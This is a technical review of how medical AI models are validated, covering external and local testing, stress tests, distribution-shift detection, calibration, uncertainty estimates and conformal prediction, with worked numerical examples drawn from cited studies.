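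Many models never undergo an external test. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found that 27 of 75 studies of sepsis patients in intensive care included one. Studies that do use outside data may not also report the internal result. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026) found that only one of 13 studies of breast cancer detection reported both, so nobody can calculate the drop in performance for the other 12.

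### One outside test or many local ones

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that medicine trusts external validation too much. Researchers usually choose outside data for convenience, so the patients may not resemble those on whom hospitals will use the model. A good result supports a claim about one hospital in one period, yet companies sell the same model across whole continents. Epic's early sepsis model, for instance, did much worse in later studies than the company had reported. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* (Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues, 2025) reports that an FDA-cleared neck fracture detector had a sensitivity of about 90% in one large study but about 55% in a later evaluation in ordinary practice.

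Many models also use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order. Youssef and colleagues doubt that such a model should work equally well everywhere. They would want to know how a model for predicting readmissions could do as well in Mumbai as in Palo Alto and Durham, given the differences in patients, care and record-keeping.

Their alternative is recurring local validation. Before using a model, a hospital tests it on its own past records, then runs it silently on live patients and compares the output with what happened. The hospital can adjust the model with the data it collects, and it repeats the test for as long as the model is in use. Repeated testing is already standard practice for learned models in other industries. Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, report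 growing calls for this kind of testing.

Small hospitals would struggle to collect enough cases for a local test. A hospital that takes 20 chest X-rays a day, of which 1% show pneumonia, as in Indiana, would need more than six months to collect 39 cases. If the model flagged 35 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 76% to 96%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the hospital would need about 85 cases, which would take well over a year to collect. Doctors would also have to label the X-rays. The hospital might replace its scanner in that time, which could change the model's accuracy.

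A model can also pass local tests by relying on shortcuts. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, and it made no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A model adjusted to that hospital's data could use differences between the scanners to predict pneumonia, pass every local test, and fail once the emergency department switched to the other make. An external test might reveal the problem before then.

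Testing a model at many sites does not automatically support a general claim about it. If each hospital adjusts its own copy of the model and labels cases in its own way, the results describe different models doing slightly different tasks. Even if 100 hospitals tested the same frozen model and it worked equally well in all of them, about five would find a statistically significant change in performance by chance at the usual 5% level.

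Reviews that pool results from many studies can find a very wide range of performance. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) combined 22 studies of models that predict sepsis more than four hours ahead. The average AUROC was 0.926, but the 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, was 0.685 to 0.986. The studies tested different models, so the range for any one model may be narrower. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) pooled only externally validated models and found an average of 0.794, but the results also varied so much that its authors warn against treating the figure as general.

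Variation this large supports Youssef and colleagues' main point, because a model's average performance across hospitals is a poor predictor of how it will perform at the next one. But they go too far in suggesting that external validation may not be necessary. A small hospital can use results from several outside sites for free, and it has little reason to spend a year testing a model that failed at most of them. If the model did well at those sites, a modest local test can still catch a large failure. Thirty-nine cases are plenty to distinguish a sensitivity of 55% from one of 90%.

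### Unfamiliar patients or a failing model

Results from other sites would be more useful if a hospital could tell how closely its patients resembled those in the study. Youssef and colleagues object that there is no validated measure of similarity between populations. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) propose scoring each patient separately with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them.

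Developers train an autoencoder on records from the development hospitals, leaving out patients whose records they used to train the predictive model. The autoencoder reconstructs the records of similar patients accurately and those of unusual patients badly, so the size of the error measures how unfamiliar a patient is. An older approach trains a classifier to distinguish the development hospitals' patients from a new hospital's, which requires both sets of records for each new comparison. Developers can instead send the trained autoencoder to any number of hospitals without sharing the records used to train it.

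The tester next looks at how the predictive model's errors vary with how much patients differ from those in the development data. Separately, the tester reweights the outside patients so that their mix of characteristics matches that data. If the drop in performance disappears, unfamiliar patients explain it. If it remains, the model also does worse on familiar kinds of patients, perhaps because it fitted quirks of its training data or because the same characteristics carry a different risk at the new hospital.

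Azizmalayeri and colleagues used data from 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new heart valve through a catheter. They trained a logistic regression model on four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test site. They evaluated the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

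The model performed worse at the outside hospital in four of the five cases. After matching, the gap shrank or vanished for Hospitals 1, 3 and 4 but remained for Hospital 5. An ordinary external test would have treated all four gaps as evidence against the model. At Hospital 4, the error rose gradually as patients became less familiar to the model, then jumped for the least familiar tenth. The researchers conclude that the model tested there is still suitable for the hospitals that developed it, if software withholds predictions for very unusual patients. Hospital 4 would need an adapted model because many of its patients were unfamiliar.

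The evidence for the method is still limited. Hospital 5 had about 45 deaths among 1,672 patients, so a tenth of its patients would include only four or five deaths on average. The Brier score also depends on how common deaths are. A model that correctly gives every patient in a group a 3% risk scores about 0.03, and one that correctly gives every patient a 10% risk scores 0.09. If unfamiliar patients are sicker, their scores will look worse even when the predictions are right. The researchers chose the Brier score because subgroup scores average to the overall score, unlike AUROCs.

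No natural cut-off separates familiar from unfamiliar patients, and matching also fails when the outside hospital has too few familiar ones. Still, calculating the similarity scores does not require knowing who died, so a small hospital could find out what share of its patients is unfamiliar long before it had enough deaths to test the predictions. The scores reflect only what the records contain, so they could miss differences in equipment or routine between two hospitals with similar patients.

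## Stress tests and measurements of distribution shift

A hospital that has ordered a new scanner has no X-rays from it yet, but testers can alter old X-rays to imitate the ones it will produce. Once the new images start arriving, it may take months to establish which patients had pneumonia. Until then, testers can check whether the new images differ from the old ones and estimate the accuracy of a pneumonia-detection model from its own scores.

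### Altered inputs

In the simplest stress test, a tester alters every input in a held-out test set in a way that shouldn't change the right answer, then measures performance again. For X-rays, this usually means adding noise, blurring the image or changing its brightness. Patient records can be altered by writing the same facts differently, such as giving a blood sugar of 90 mg/dL as 5 mmol/L, since laboratories use different units.

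Bellibatlu (2026), in *RISED*, measures the effect with a flip rate, which is the share of patients for whom an alteration *φ* changes the model's decision *d*:

*flip rate = (1/n) · Σ 1[ d(xᵢ) ≠ d(φ(xᵢ)) ]*

The bracket equals 1 if the two decisions for patient *i* differ and 0 if they match. This calculation doesn't require the right answers, so a hospital can run it on patients whose outcomes it doesn't know. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a flip that causes an error from one that corrects an error.

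Stress tests can reveal differences between models that perform similarly on ordinary data. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, compared 50 image classifiers that had similar accuracy on ordinary photographs and found that their accuracy differed on pixelated ones. Realistic alterations are hard to choose, because slight blur may not affect a model's results and heavy blur would also prevent a radiologist from reading the image. Developers also tend to train models on blurred and brightened images, so a test that uses the same alterations can make a model look more robust than it is.

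### The same patient on another scanner

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tried a more realistic alteration in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026). They trained a generative model that compresses an X-ray into hidden numbers, given the make of scanner and the patient's recorded sex. To produce a counterfactual image, they kept the hidden numbers, changed the scanner or the sex, and reconstructed the image. Most of the patient's anatomy should stay the same.

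The study used PadChest, a collection of over 160,000 chest X-rays, for detecting pneumonia, and EMBED, a collection of over 290,000 mammograms, for grading breast density. The researchers trained classifiers of three designs on images from one scanner or one sex, with three random seeds for each design. They measured how performance changed on counterfactual images, on images with five simple alterations (such as blur or higher contrast), and on real images from the other scanner or sex. They matched the real images to the original test set on the mix of diagnoses, and for PadChest also on age, so that a different mix of patients would not explain the change.

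When the X-ray scanner changed, the counterfactual images correctly predicted whether each classifier's real performance would rise or fall, and they did so again when scanner and sex changed together. They were right in 83% of cases when only the sex changed and in 96% when the mammography scanner changed. The X-ray scanner result is the most persuasive because real performance fell on one make of scanner and rose on the other, and the simple alterations did not predict the rise. The mammography result is less persuasive because performance mostly fell on the real images, so always predicting a fall would usually have been right.

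The table gives the average error in the predicted size of the change, measured in average precision for X-rays and AUROC for mammograms. Both metrics have a maximum of 1.

| Real images used for comparison | Counterfactual images | Five simple alterations |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, Philips scanner | 0.017 | 0.041–0.045 |
| X-rays, IDC scanner | 0.032 | 0.031–0.086 |
| X-rays, male patients | 0.013 | 0.018–0.027 |
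| X-rays, female patients | 0.011 | 0.017–0.037 |
| Mammograms, Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033–0.040 |
| Mammograms, Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004–0.006 |
| Mammograms, Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013–0.019 |

Counterfactual images also had the smallest error in all four tests that changed scanner and sex together. But they underestimated the fall on the Senograph 2000D by almost as much as the simple alterations did. The real changes are uncertain, since the Philips comparison set had only 121 images with pneumonia.

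The generative model also has to learn what the other scanner's images look like, so Stammel and colleagues included them in its training data. A hospital could therefore use the method without labelling new X-rays, but only for a scanner whose images someone has collected. Changing the recorded sex is harder to interpret, because it changes whatever is associated with sex in the data, possibly including how staff took the image. Radiologists have not yet assessed whether the generated images are realistic.

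### Detecting a shift

When images from the new scanner arrive, a two-sample test can show whether they differ from the old ones by more than chance. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 X-rays from each scanner. A tester labels them "old" and "new", trains a classifier on half of each group to tell them apart, and tests it on the other half. If the groups don't differ, the classifier can only guess, and should get about 500 of the remaining 1,000 images right. The count would fall outside the range 469 to 531 by chance only about 5% of the time, so 560 right answers would be good evidence of a shift.

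Another version compares averages. The tester runs each X-ray through a trained network and records the output of an inner layer, *h(x)*, which is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that summarise the image. The test statistic is the distance between the two groups' average lists:

*D = ‖ mean of h(x) over old images − mean of h(x) over new images ‖*

To see how large *D* could be by chance, the tester shuffles the images between the groups 1,000 times and recalculates *D* each time. If the real *D* is larger than 950 of the shuffled values, the difference is significant at the 5% level. This version can miss some changes. For example, if the new scanner made half the images brighter and half darker, the averages might barely differ.

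Neither version of the test measures whether a shift harms performance. A classifier that distinguishes Philips images from IDC images has the same accuracy whichever scanner is the new one, yet in the counterfactual study performance fell when the scanner changed in one direction and rose when it changed in the other. Significance also depends on the number of images, so with a million X-rays the test would detect differences too small to matter. The test misses harmful changes that leave the inputs unchanged, such as a new treatment that makes a model's predictions of pneumonia deaths too high.

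In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) use the example of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. They introduced several faults into the model's data and tracked them over twelve weeks. In week 6, missing profile information for a substantial share of users set off an alert, but restoring it would have improved the predictions very little. A change in how the system coded payment types did more damage.

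### Estimating accuracy without labels

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. If the pneumonia model gives a patient a 20% chance of pneumonia and so answers "no", its confidence is 80%. If the model is well calibrated for a group of new patients, its average confidence over the group equals its expected accuracy on them.

Thresholded confidence estimates a model's accuracy in a new setting without requiring calibrated confidence scores. The tester sets a confidence cut-off on earlier patients with known answers, so that the share of patients above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new patients above the same cut-off is the estimated accuracy in the new setting. The method assumes that the number of new cases above the cut-off still matches the number of right answers.

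Both assumptions can fail together. Suppose the model has learned to associate X-rays from a portable scanner with pneumonia, because the old hospital used that scanner for its sickest patients. The new hospital uses a portable scanner for nearly everyone, so the model makes many confident mistakes.

| Model's confidence | Old hospital: patients | Old hospital: right | New hospital: patients | New hospital: right |
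|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 600 | 450 |
| 75% | 100 | 75 | 200 | 150 |
| 65% | 100 | 65 | 200 | 130 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 730 |

At the old hospital, accuracy and average confidence are both 90%, and 90% of patients are above the 70% confidence cut-off. At the new hospital, the estimated accuracy is 85% using average confidence and 80% using thresholded confidence, but the true accuracy is 73%. The tester cannot notice the problem, because the estimates would be the same if the confident answers were right as often as before.

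Other methods make a different assumption. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that average confidence was more sensitive to changes in the mix of predicted classes than a method that compares the model's outputs with the training data's class mix. That method's errors mostly stayed below 10 percentage points, which is still too large for many medical uses. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) proposes adding a second, broadly trained model, because a shift can bias the outputs of the model under test.

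A tester can also estimate accuracy on new patients by reweighting the old patients to match them. This works if patients with the same recorded characteristics still have the same outcomes. Leest and colleagues used data from a streaming service to show how the method fails. Recorded listening can drop because people listen less, in which case more of them will leave the service, or because a database fault fills in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The recorded shift may look the same in both cases.

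The model's F1 score combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of leavers it finds, and runs from 0 to 1. Reweighting estimated this score with an average error of 0.01 when behaviour had really changed. After a simulated database fault, its average error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed. A method that pairs each new record with an old customer and keeps the old outcome did better after the fault, with an error of 0.05, but its error was 0.41 after the change in behaviour.

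They use the system's logs to identify the faults, reproduce them in the old data, and reweight only on fields that the faults did not affect. They tested this on TableShift, a benchmark of twelve public tabular datasets, after deleting some of the data. The average error in estimated accuracy was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for ordinary reweighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. In most of these tests, though, they gave the method full information about the faults, which they had introduced themselves. In the streaming example, the method failed to detect a sharp drop in performance in a week when the share of people leaving nearly doubled.

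### Familiar accuracy as a guide

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that the models with the best ordinary test scores often also do best on shifted data. The study plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. With both axes rescaled, the points often fell close to a straight line. For 219 models that classify everyday photographs, tested on a newly collected set, the fit had an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect line. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on images from later years, it was 0.984.

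The models were generally less accurate on the shifted data, so the line helps mainly with ranking them. To predict how far accuracy will fall, someone must first test several models on labelled data from the new setting.

The most important exception for medicine was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals used to test models that detect breast cancer. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relation can reverse when the data are noisy and the inputs contain irrelevant features, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse elsewhere. Medical labels often contain errors, so a hospital should not assume that the usual pattern holds.

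### Benchmarks since WILDS

Camelyon17 and the satellite images belong to WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines six WILDS datasets with 23 others to test ten methods of predicting performance without labels. It provides 1,444 trained models and measures how well each method ranks them using rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relation, and −1 is exactly backwards.

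One method in the table relies on a pattern like the one Miller and colleagues found, but uses how often models agree with one another in place of known answers.

| Shifted data | Thresholded confidence | Change in average confidence | Agreement | Methods above 0.7, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with artificial noise, blur and so on (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Satellite images from other times and regions (FMoW) | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 4 |
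| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of the worst-served patient group (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 |

Earlier studies had tested these methods mostly on artificial corruptions, where they work well. On the two medical datasets, a hospital that picked its model by agreement would have tended to pick a worse one. The benchmark is also lenient in that a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still get a perfect score for ranking.

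*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a distinction from another benchmark, OoDBench+, that helps explain the failures. In a diversity shift, the model receives kinds of input that were absent from its training data. In a correlation shift, a misleading association in the training data weakens or reverses, as with the portable scanner. Nine of the ten methods worked on a dataset where mainly the backgrounds of the photographs changed, but at most one worked on each of three datasets built around misleading associations. Yu, Li and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident on such datasets. In one of the three, models had learned to associate blond hair with being female, and were confident that blond men were not blond. Shortcuts of this kind have already misled models for COVID-19 and pneumonia, so hospitals most need warnings about the shifts for which label-free estimates are least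 trustworthy.

### A test battery and its pass marks

*RISED* combines checks of reliability, inclusivity, sensitivity, equity and deployability into one battery for use before a silent trial. Unusually, "reliability" here covers only stability when inputs change slightly, and "sensitivity" is how many decisions change when the hospital moves the model's threshold.

Bellibatlu tried the battery on a model with an AUROC of 0.961, using 2,000 test patients. The table shows the main measure for each dimension.

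| Dimension | Main measure | Default limit | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Average flip rate over four alterations | Below 5% | 6.4% (5.8–7.0%) | Fail |
| Inclusivity | Largest gap in AUROC between patient groups | At most 0.05 | 0.059 (0.042–0.066) | Inconclusive |
| Sensitivity | Largest share of decisions that change as the threshold moves | At most 10% | 19.9% (18.3–21.7%) | Fail |
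| Equity | Correlation of scores with a measure of medical need | At least 0.70 | 0.60 (0.57–0.63) | Diagnostic only |
| Deployability | Time to score all the patients | At most 500 ms | 1.4 ms | Pass |

A model passes a check if the whole interval is on the right side of the limit and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more patients. The equity check never blocks release, because its result depends on how the tester measures need. The correlation rose to 0.73 when the measure of need was the outcome itself.

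The patients were synthetic, and a formula generated their outcomes from the same information that the model received. The AUROC of 0.961 therefore doesn't show clinical skill, but the example shows that a model with a high AUROC can still make unstable decisions. Two other kinds of model, with AUROCs of 0.963 and 0.955, had flip rates of only 2.7% and 1.9%. A buyer choosing among the three would learn about this difference in stability from the battery, but not from the AUROCs.

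Bellibatlu also trained models on six sets of real data from American hospitals and health surveys. Five passed the reliability check and five failed the sensitivity check, with one inconclusive result on each. The failures reflect the design of the sensitivity check as much as the models. The check moves the decision threshold from 10% to 90% and compares the decisions with those at 50%. A well-calibrated model of a disease that is hard to predict will give many patients a risk between 10% and 50%, so it will often fail. Few hospitals would move a threshold that far. Moving it by only 5 percentage points changed about 2% of decisions for the synthetic patients.

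The inclusivity result depends on which groups the tester compares. The gap of 0.059 was between patients aged 75 or over and patients whose race was recorded as "other". Among racial groups alone, the gap was 0.031, which is within the limit. Small groups can also widen the gap by chance. In a 2024 health survey, two groups had about 14 and 26 test patients. Leaving them out reduced the gap from 0.328 to 0.221, but the model still failed.

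Bellibatlu chose the default limits as starting values, informed by published conventions, and tells users to recalibrate them for each use. For example, the 5% flip rate comes from a common error tolerance in validating prediction models, and the correlation of 0.70 comes from the usual description of a "strong" relationship. No study has yet shown that models within these limits do less harm to patients than models outside them.

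A hospital could instead base the limit on the consequences of an error. If it will accept at most two extra missed cases per 100 pneumonia patients when the scanner changes, it should count those misses, which requires labelled cases. A general flip rate would mix them with extra false alarms and corrected errors. The analysis plan should also specify the limit and the list of alterations, since either can change the result. The synthetic model failed on reliability with a 5% limit but would have passed with a 7.5% limit. It would also have passed at 5% if the tester had only rescaled patients' ages, without adding random noise.

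## Uncertainty estimates and their guarantees

The tests described so far measure how often a model is wrong across a group of patients. A radiologist reading one X-ray also needs to know how much to trust the output for that patient. If most of a model's errors had low confidence scores, staff could check the low-confidence cases themselves and leave the rest to the model.

Medical machine learning papers seldom address uncertainty. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) searched nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023 and found that only 0.3% of the machine learning articles mentioned the quantification, management or evaluation of uncertainty in their title, abstract or keywords. The true share is probably higher, because the search would have missed papers that used only other words, such as "calibration".

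### Noise and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability that the inputs cannot resolve. If early pneumonia and mild heart failure look the same on an X-ray, collecting another 10,000 X-rays will not separate them, but a doctor can order another test, such as a blood test. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If the training data included only a few children, the model's outputs for children are uncertain in this sense. The developers can reduce this uncertainty by adding more X-rays of children, and until they do, the hospital has a reason not to use the model on children.

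A single probability does not distinguish between uncertainty due to mixed outcomes and uncertainty due to missing data. A predicted 50% chance of pneumonia could mean that the training data contained many similar patients, half of whom had pneumonia, or that it contained no similar patients.

Disagreement among the people who label the data can also cause calibration error. Suppose a third of radiologists would diagnose pneumonia from an image, but the data set records only the majority's "no". A model trained on many such images learns to give them a probability near zero. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes ambiguous labels as a source of calibration error that earlier correction methods did not address.

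### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts patients into bins by predicted probability, compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of patients who were ill, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of patients:

*ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | average prediction in bin b − observed frequency in bin b |*

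Suppose a model gives 500 patients a 10% chance of pneumonia, and 8% of them have it. It gives another 100 patients an 80% chance, and 60% of them have it. The gaps are 0.02 and 0.20, so:

*ECE = (500/600) × 0.02 + (100/600) × 0.20 ≈ 0.017 + 0.033 = 0.05*

Papers on image classification usually sort cases by the model's confidence in its chosen answer instead. This gives the same result here, because the model's "no" answers have 90% confidence and are right 92% of the time.

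Most of the 0.05 error comes from the 100 patients whom doctors are most likely to treat, so it matters more than its size suggests. A model can also have a low ECE without being useful. In this example, 100 of the 600 patients are ill, so a model that gave everyone a 17% chance of illness would have an ECE of almost zero without telling any two patients apart. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that ECE also depends on how the tester draws the bins and is unstable in small test sets. They report the Brier score alongside it.

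### Temperature scaling

Developers can correct a model's probabilities after training. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by one number, *T*, before converting them to probabilities. A *T* above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a *T* below 1 raises it. In a yes-or-no model, for example, *T* = 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so odds of 9 to 1 (90%) become 3 to 1 (75%). Developers choose the *T* that gives the highest probability to the true answers on labelled cases kept out of training.

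*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) notes that temperature scaling leaves the ranking of cases by uncertainty unchanged. It therefore cannot help staff find the errors, because the doubtful patients are the same ones as before.

A temperature fitted at one hospital may also be wrong for another. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on Stanford's CheXpert collection to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, then tested them on X-rays from a Boston hospital. Both networks looked underconfident on 202 Stanford images, so the fitted temperatures, all between 0.74 and 0.82, raised their confidence. In Boston these corrections hardly changed the calibration error, which was still 0.181 and 0.105 for the two networks on fluid. Average confidence in wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and condition,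 in one case from 72% to 76%.

Zhang and colleagues stress that last result, but it follows from the arithmetic, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence in every answer, right or wrong. Their finding that a correction fitted at Stanford did not consistently help in Boston is more informative. Differences in labelling may explain part of the error in Boston, since the networks were trained to count uncertain mentions of a condition as positive, while the Boston test excluded images with such mentions.

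### Ensembles and dropout sampling

To build an ensemble, developers train several networks of the same design separately, each from different random starting weights. They then average the outputs and treat disagreement among the networks as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose five networks give one patient probabilities of 38%, 39%, 40%, 41% and 42%, and give another patient 5%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 85%. The average is 40% for both, but the training data constrained the prediction more tightly for the first patient than for the second. This method fails if all five networks learned the same shortcut, because they will then agree on a wrong answer.

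Dropout sampling is an alternative that takes less computation because it requires training only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in dropout sampling they leave it on, run the same X-ray through the network perhaps 50 times, and measure how much the outputs vary.

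Ensembles usually improve calibration, although the gain can be modest. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of software that outlines brain tumours, an ensemble of three networks lowered the calibration error on 271 held-out scans from about 0.07 to about 0.06. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) found ensembles better calibrated than dropout sampling alone. On images from an outside source, higher uncertainty went with lower accuracy.

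Ovadia and colleagues (2019) carried out the best-known early comparison under distribution shift. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), they found that corrections applied after training fell short, while ensembles stayed calibrated. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* reports that ensembles also deteriorated significantly in the same study. Both descriptions can be fair if ensembles deteriorated less than the alternatives.

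*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated Ovadia and colleagues' protocol on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Heavy corruption of the photographs reduced the accuracy of dropout sampling from 94% to 58% and raised its calibration error from 0.021 to 0.251. Ordinary ensembles had the best accuracy and calibration throughout. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), which used tabular data, also found that the differences between methods grew under shift.

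Artificial corruption is a poor guide to real changes in data, so the comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues is stronger evidence. They trained 420 models for eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts. Four of the tasks were medical: mammograms from other scanners, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from other sources, and tissue slides with different staining. The best-calibrated results came from ensembles of three networks that started from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images.

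Temperature scaling gave better calibration on shifted data when applied to each network before averaging, but often gave better calibration on familiar data when applied after averaging. For single networks, calibration under shift improved when some photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, were added to the labelled images used to fit the temperature. This is probably because a network gives overconfident answers on these photographs, which raises the temperature and lowers confidence on all images. That would also explain why adding them sometimes made calibration worse on familiar data. A developer may therefore have to choose between good calibration at the original hospital and good calibration elsewhere.

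### Inputs unlike the training data

A pneumonia model that receives an X-ray of a knee will still output a probability of pneumonia. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs are meant to catch such cases before anyone reads the output. The simplest detector flags inputs on which the model has low confidence. Others use disagreement within an ensemble, or the distance between the new image and the training images in one of the network's inner layers. *Don't Collapse Your Features* compared several detectors and found that the best performer was a distance that accounts for the spread of the training images.

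Uncertainty estimates can fail to detect even large differences from the training data. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* tested networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles by mixing in photographs of house numbers. Dropout sampling separated the house numbers from the familiar photographs with an AUROC of 0.884, so in about one in nine pairs containing one of each, it gave the familiar photograph the higher uncertainty. Ensembles did better. Differences in deployment can be much smaller, as when a chest X-ray comes from a new scanner.

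A model does not always get unfamiliar inputs wrong, just as a detected shift does not always harm performance. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are most useful for catching gross mistakes, such as an image of the wrong body part or a corrupted file.

### Referring uncertain cases to a person

A hospital can let the model handle the cases with the highest confidence and refer the others to a radiologist. Suppose the pneumonia model makes 100 errors in 1,000 patients, most of them in uncertain cases.

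| Share referred | Errors among referred patients | Patients left to the model | Errors left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 20% | 60 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 40% | 80 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% |
| 60% | 90 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |

The first 200 referrals catch 60 errors, and the last 200 only 10. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, referring 20% of patients would remove only 20% of the errors, and the error rate among the remaining patients would stay at 10%. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, describes the curve that plots the error rate against the share of cases kept. The area under the curve summarises how well the model ranks its own errors, but a hospital still has to choose a point on the curve based on how many X-rays its radiologists can read and how much harm an error does.

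A confidence cut-off can come with a statistical guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) tested a procedure that picks the cut-off so that accuracy above it reaches a target with a chosen probability. The procedure needs many labelled cases, because a strict cut-off leaves few cases on which to measure accuracy. On Camelyon17 tissue images, it could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 labelled images than with 1,000. By the rule of three, supporting an error rate below 1% takes about 300 cases above the cut-off with no errors.

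Referral does not catch confident errors. In Boston, one of Zhang and colleagues' networks raised eight false alarms for a collapsed lung with at least 90% confidence, so a referral rule based on confidence would have left all eight patients to the model. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the output looked the same for these errors as for correct detections, where 15 of 18 centred on the upper right lung. The researchers suspect that the network had learned where collapsed lungs tended to appear in the Stanford data, but their evidence is a small set of images judged by eye.

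### Split conformal prediction

The methods described so far produce uncertainty estimates that may or may not be reliable. Conformal prediction turns these estimates into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on coverage, which is how often the set contains the true answer. The standard version is split conformal prediction.

1. Train the model and freeze it.
2. Take *n* labelled calibration cases that played no part in training. Give each a score that is high when the model assigned a low probability to the true answer, such as *s* = 1 − *p*(true answer).
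3. Choose the tolerated miss rate *α*. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold *q*, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score of every possible answer, and put each answer with a score of at most *q* in the prediction set.

The guarantee, which Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, state in this form, is:

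*P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α*

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the *n* + 1 cases is equally likely. Patients drawn at random from the same hospital in the same period are exchangeable. A patient from a different hospital generally isn't exchangeable with them.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, *k* = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.65. The set then contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 35%. If the model gives a patient 92% for pneumonia, 5% for heart failure and 3% for neither, the set is {pneumonia}. With 55%, 38% and 7%, it is {pneumonia, heart failure}. With 34%, 33% and 33%, it is empty.

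To prove this, we add the new patient's score for the true answer to the 99 calibration scores. Because the cases are exchangeable, this score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, assuming no ties. The set contains the true answer exactly when the new score is in the first 90 places, which has probability 90/100. In general the probability is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − *α* by the choice of *k*, and ties can only increase it.

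The proof does not require a good model. A poor model gives low probabilities to many true answers, which raises the threshold and produces large sets. Evaluators therefore have to consider coverage together with the size of the sets.

### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, but a hospital usually calibrates once. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured the effect of this on images of nine kinds of colon tissue. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. The shortfall disappeared with 200 images.

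Theory predicts almost the same figure. With 10 cases, the threshold is the highest score, and the chance that it covers less than 85% of patients is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With 99 cases, coverage will be between about 83% and 95% in 95 of 100 calibrations. A hospital that wants to be confident of 90% coverage must therefore set a target above 90% or collect more cases.

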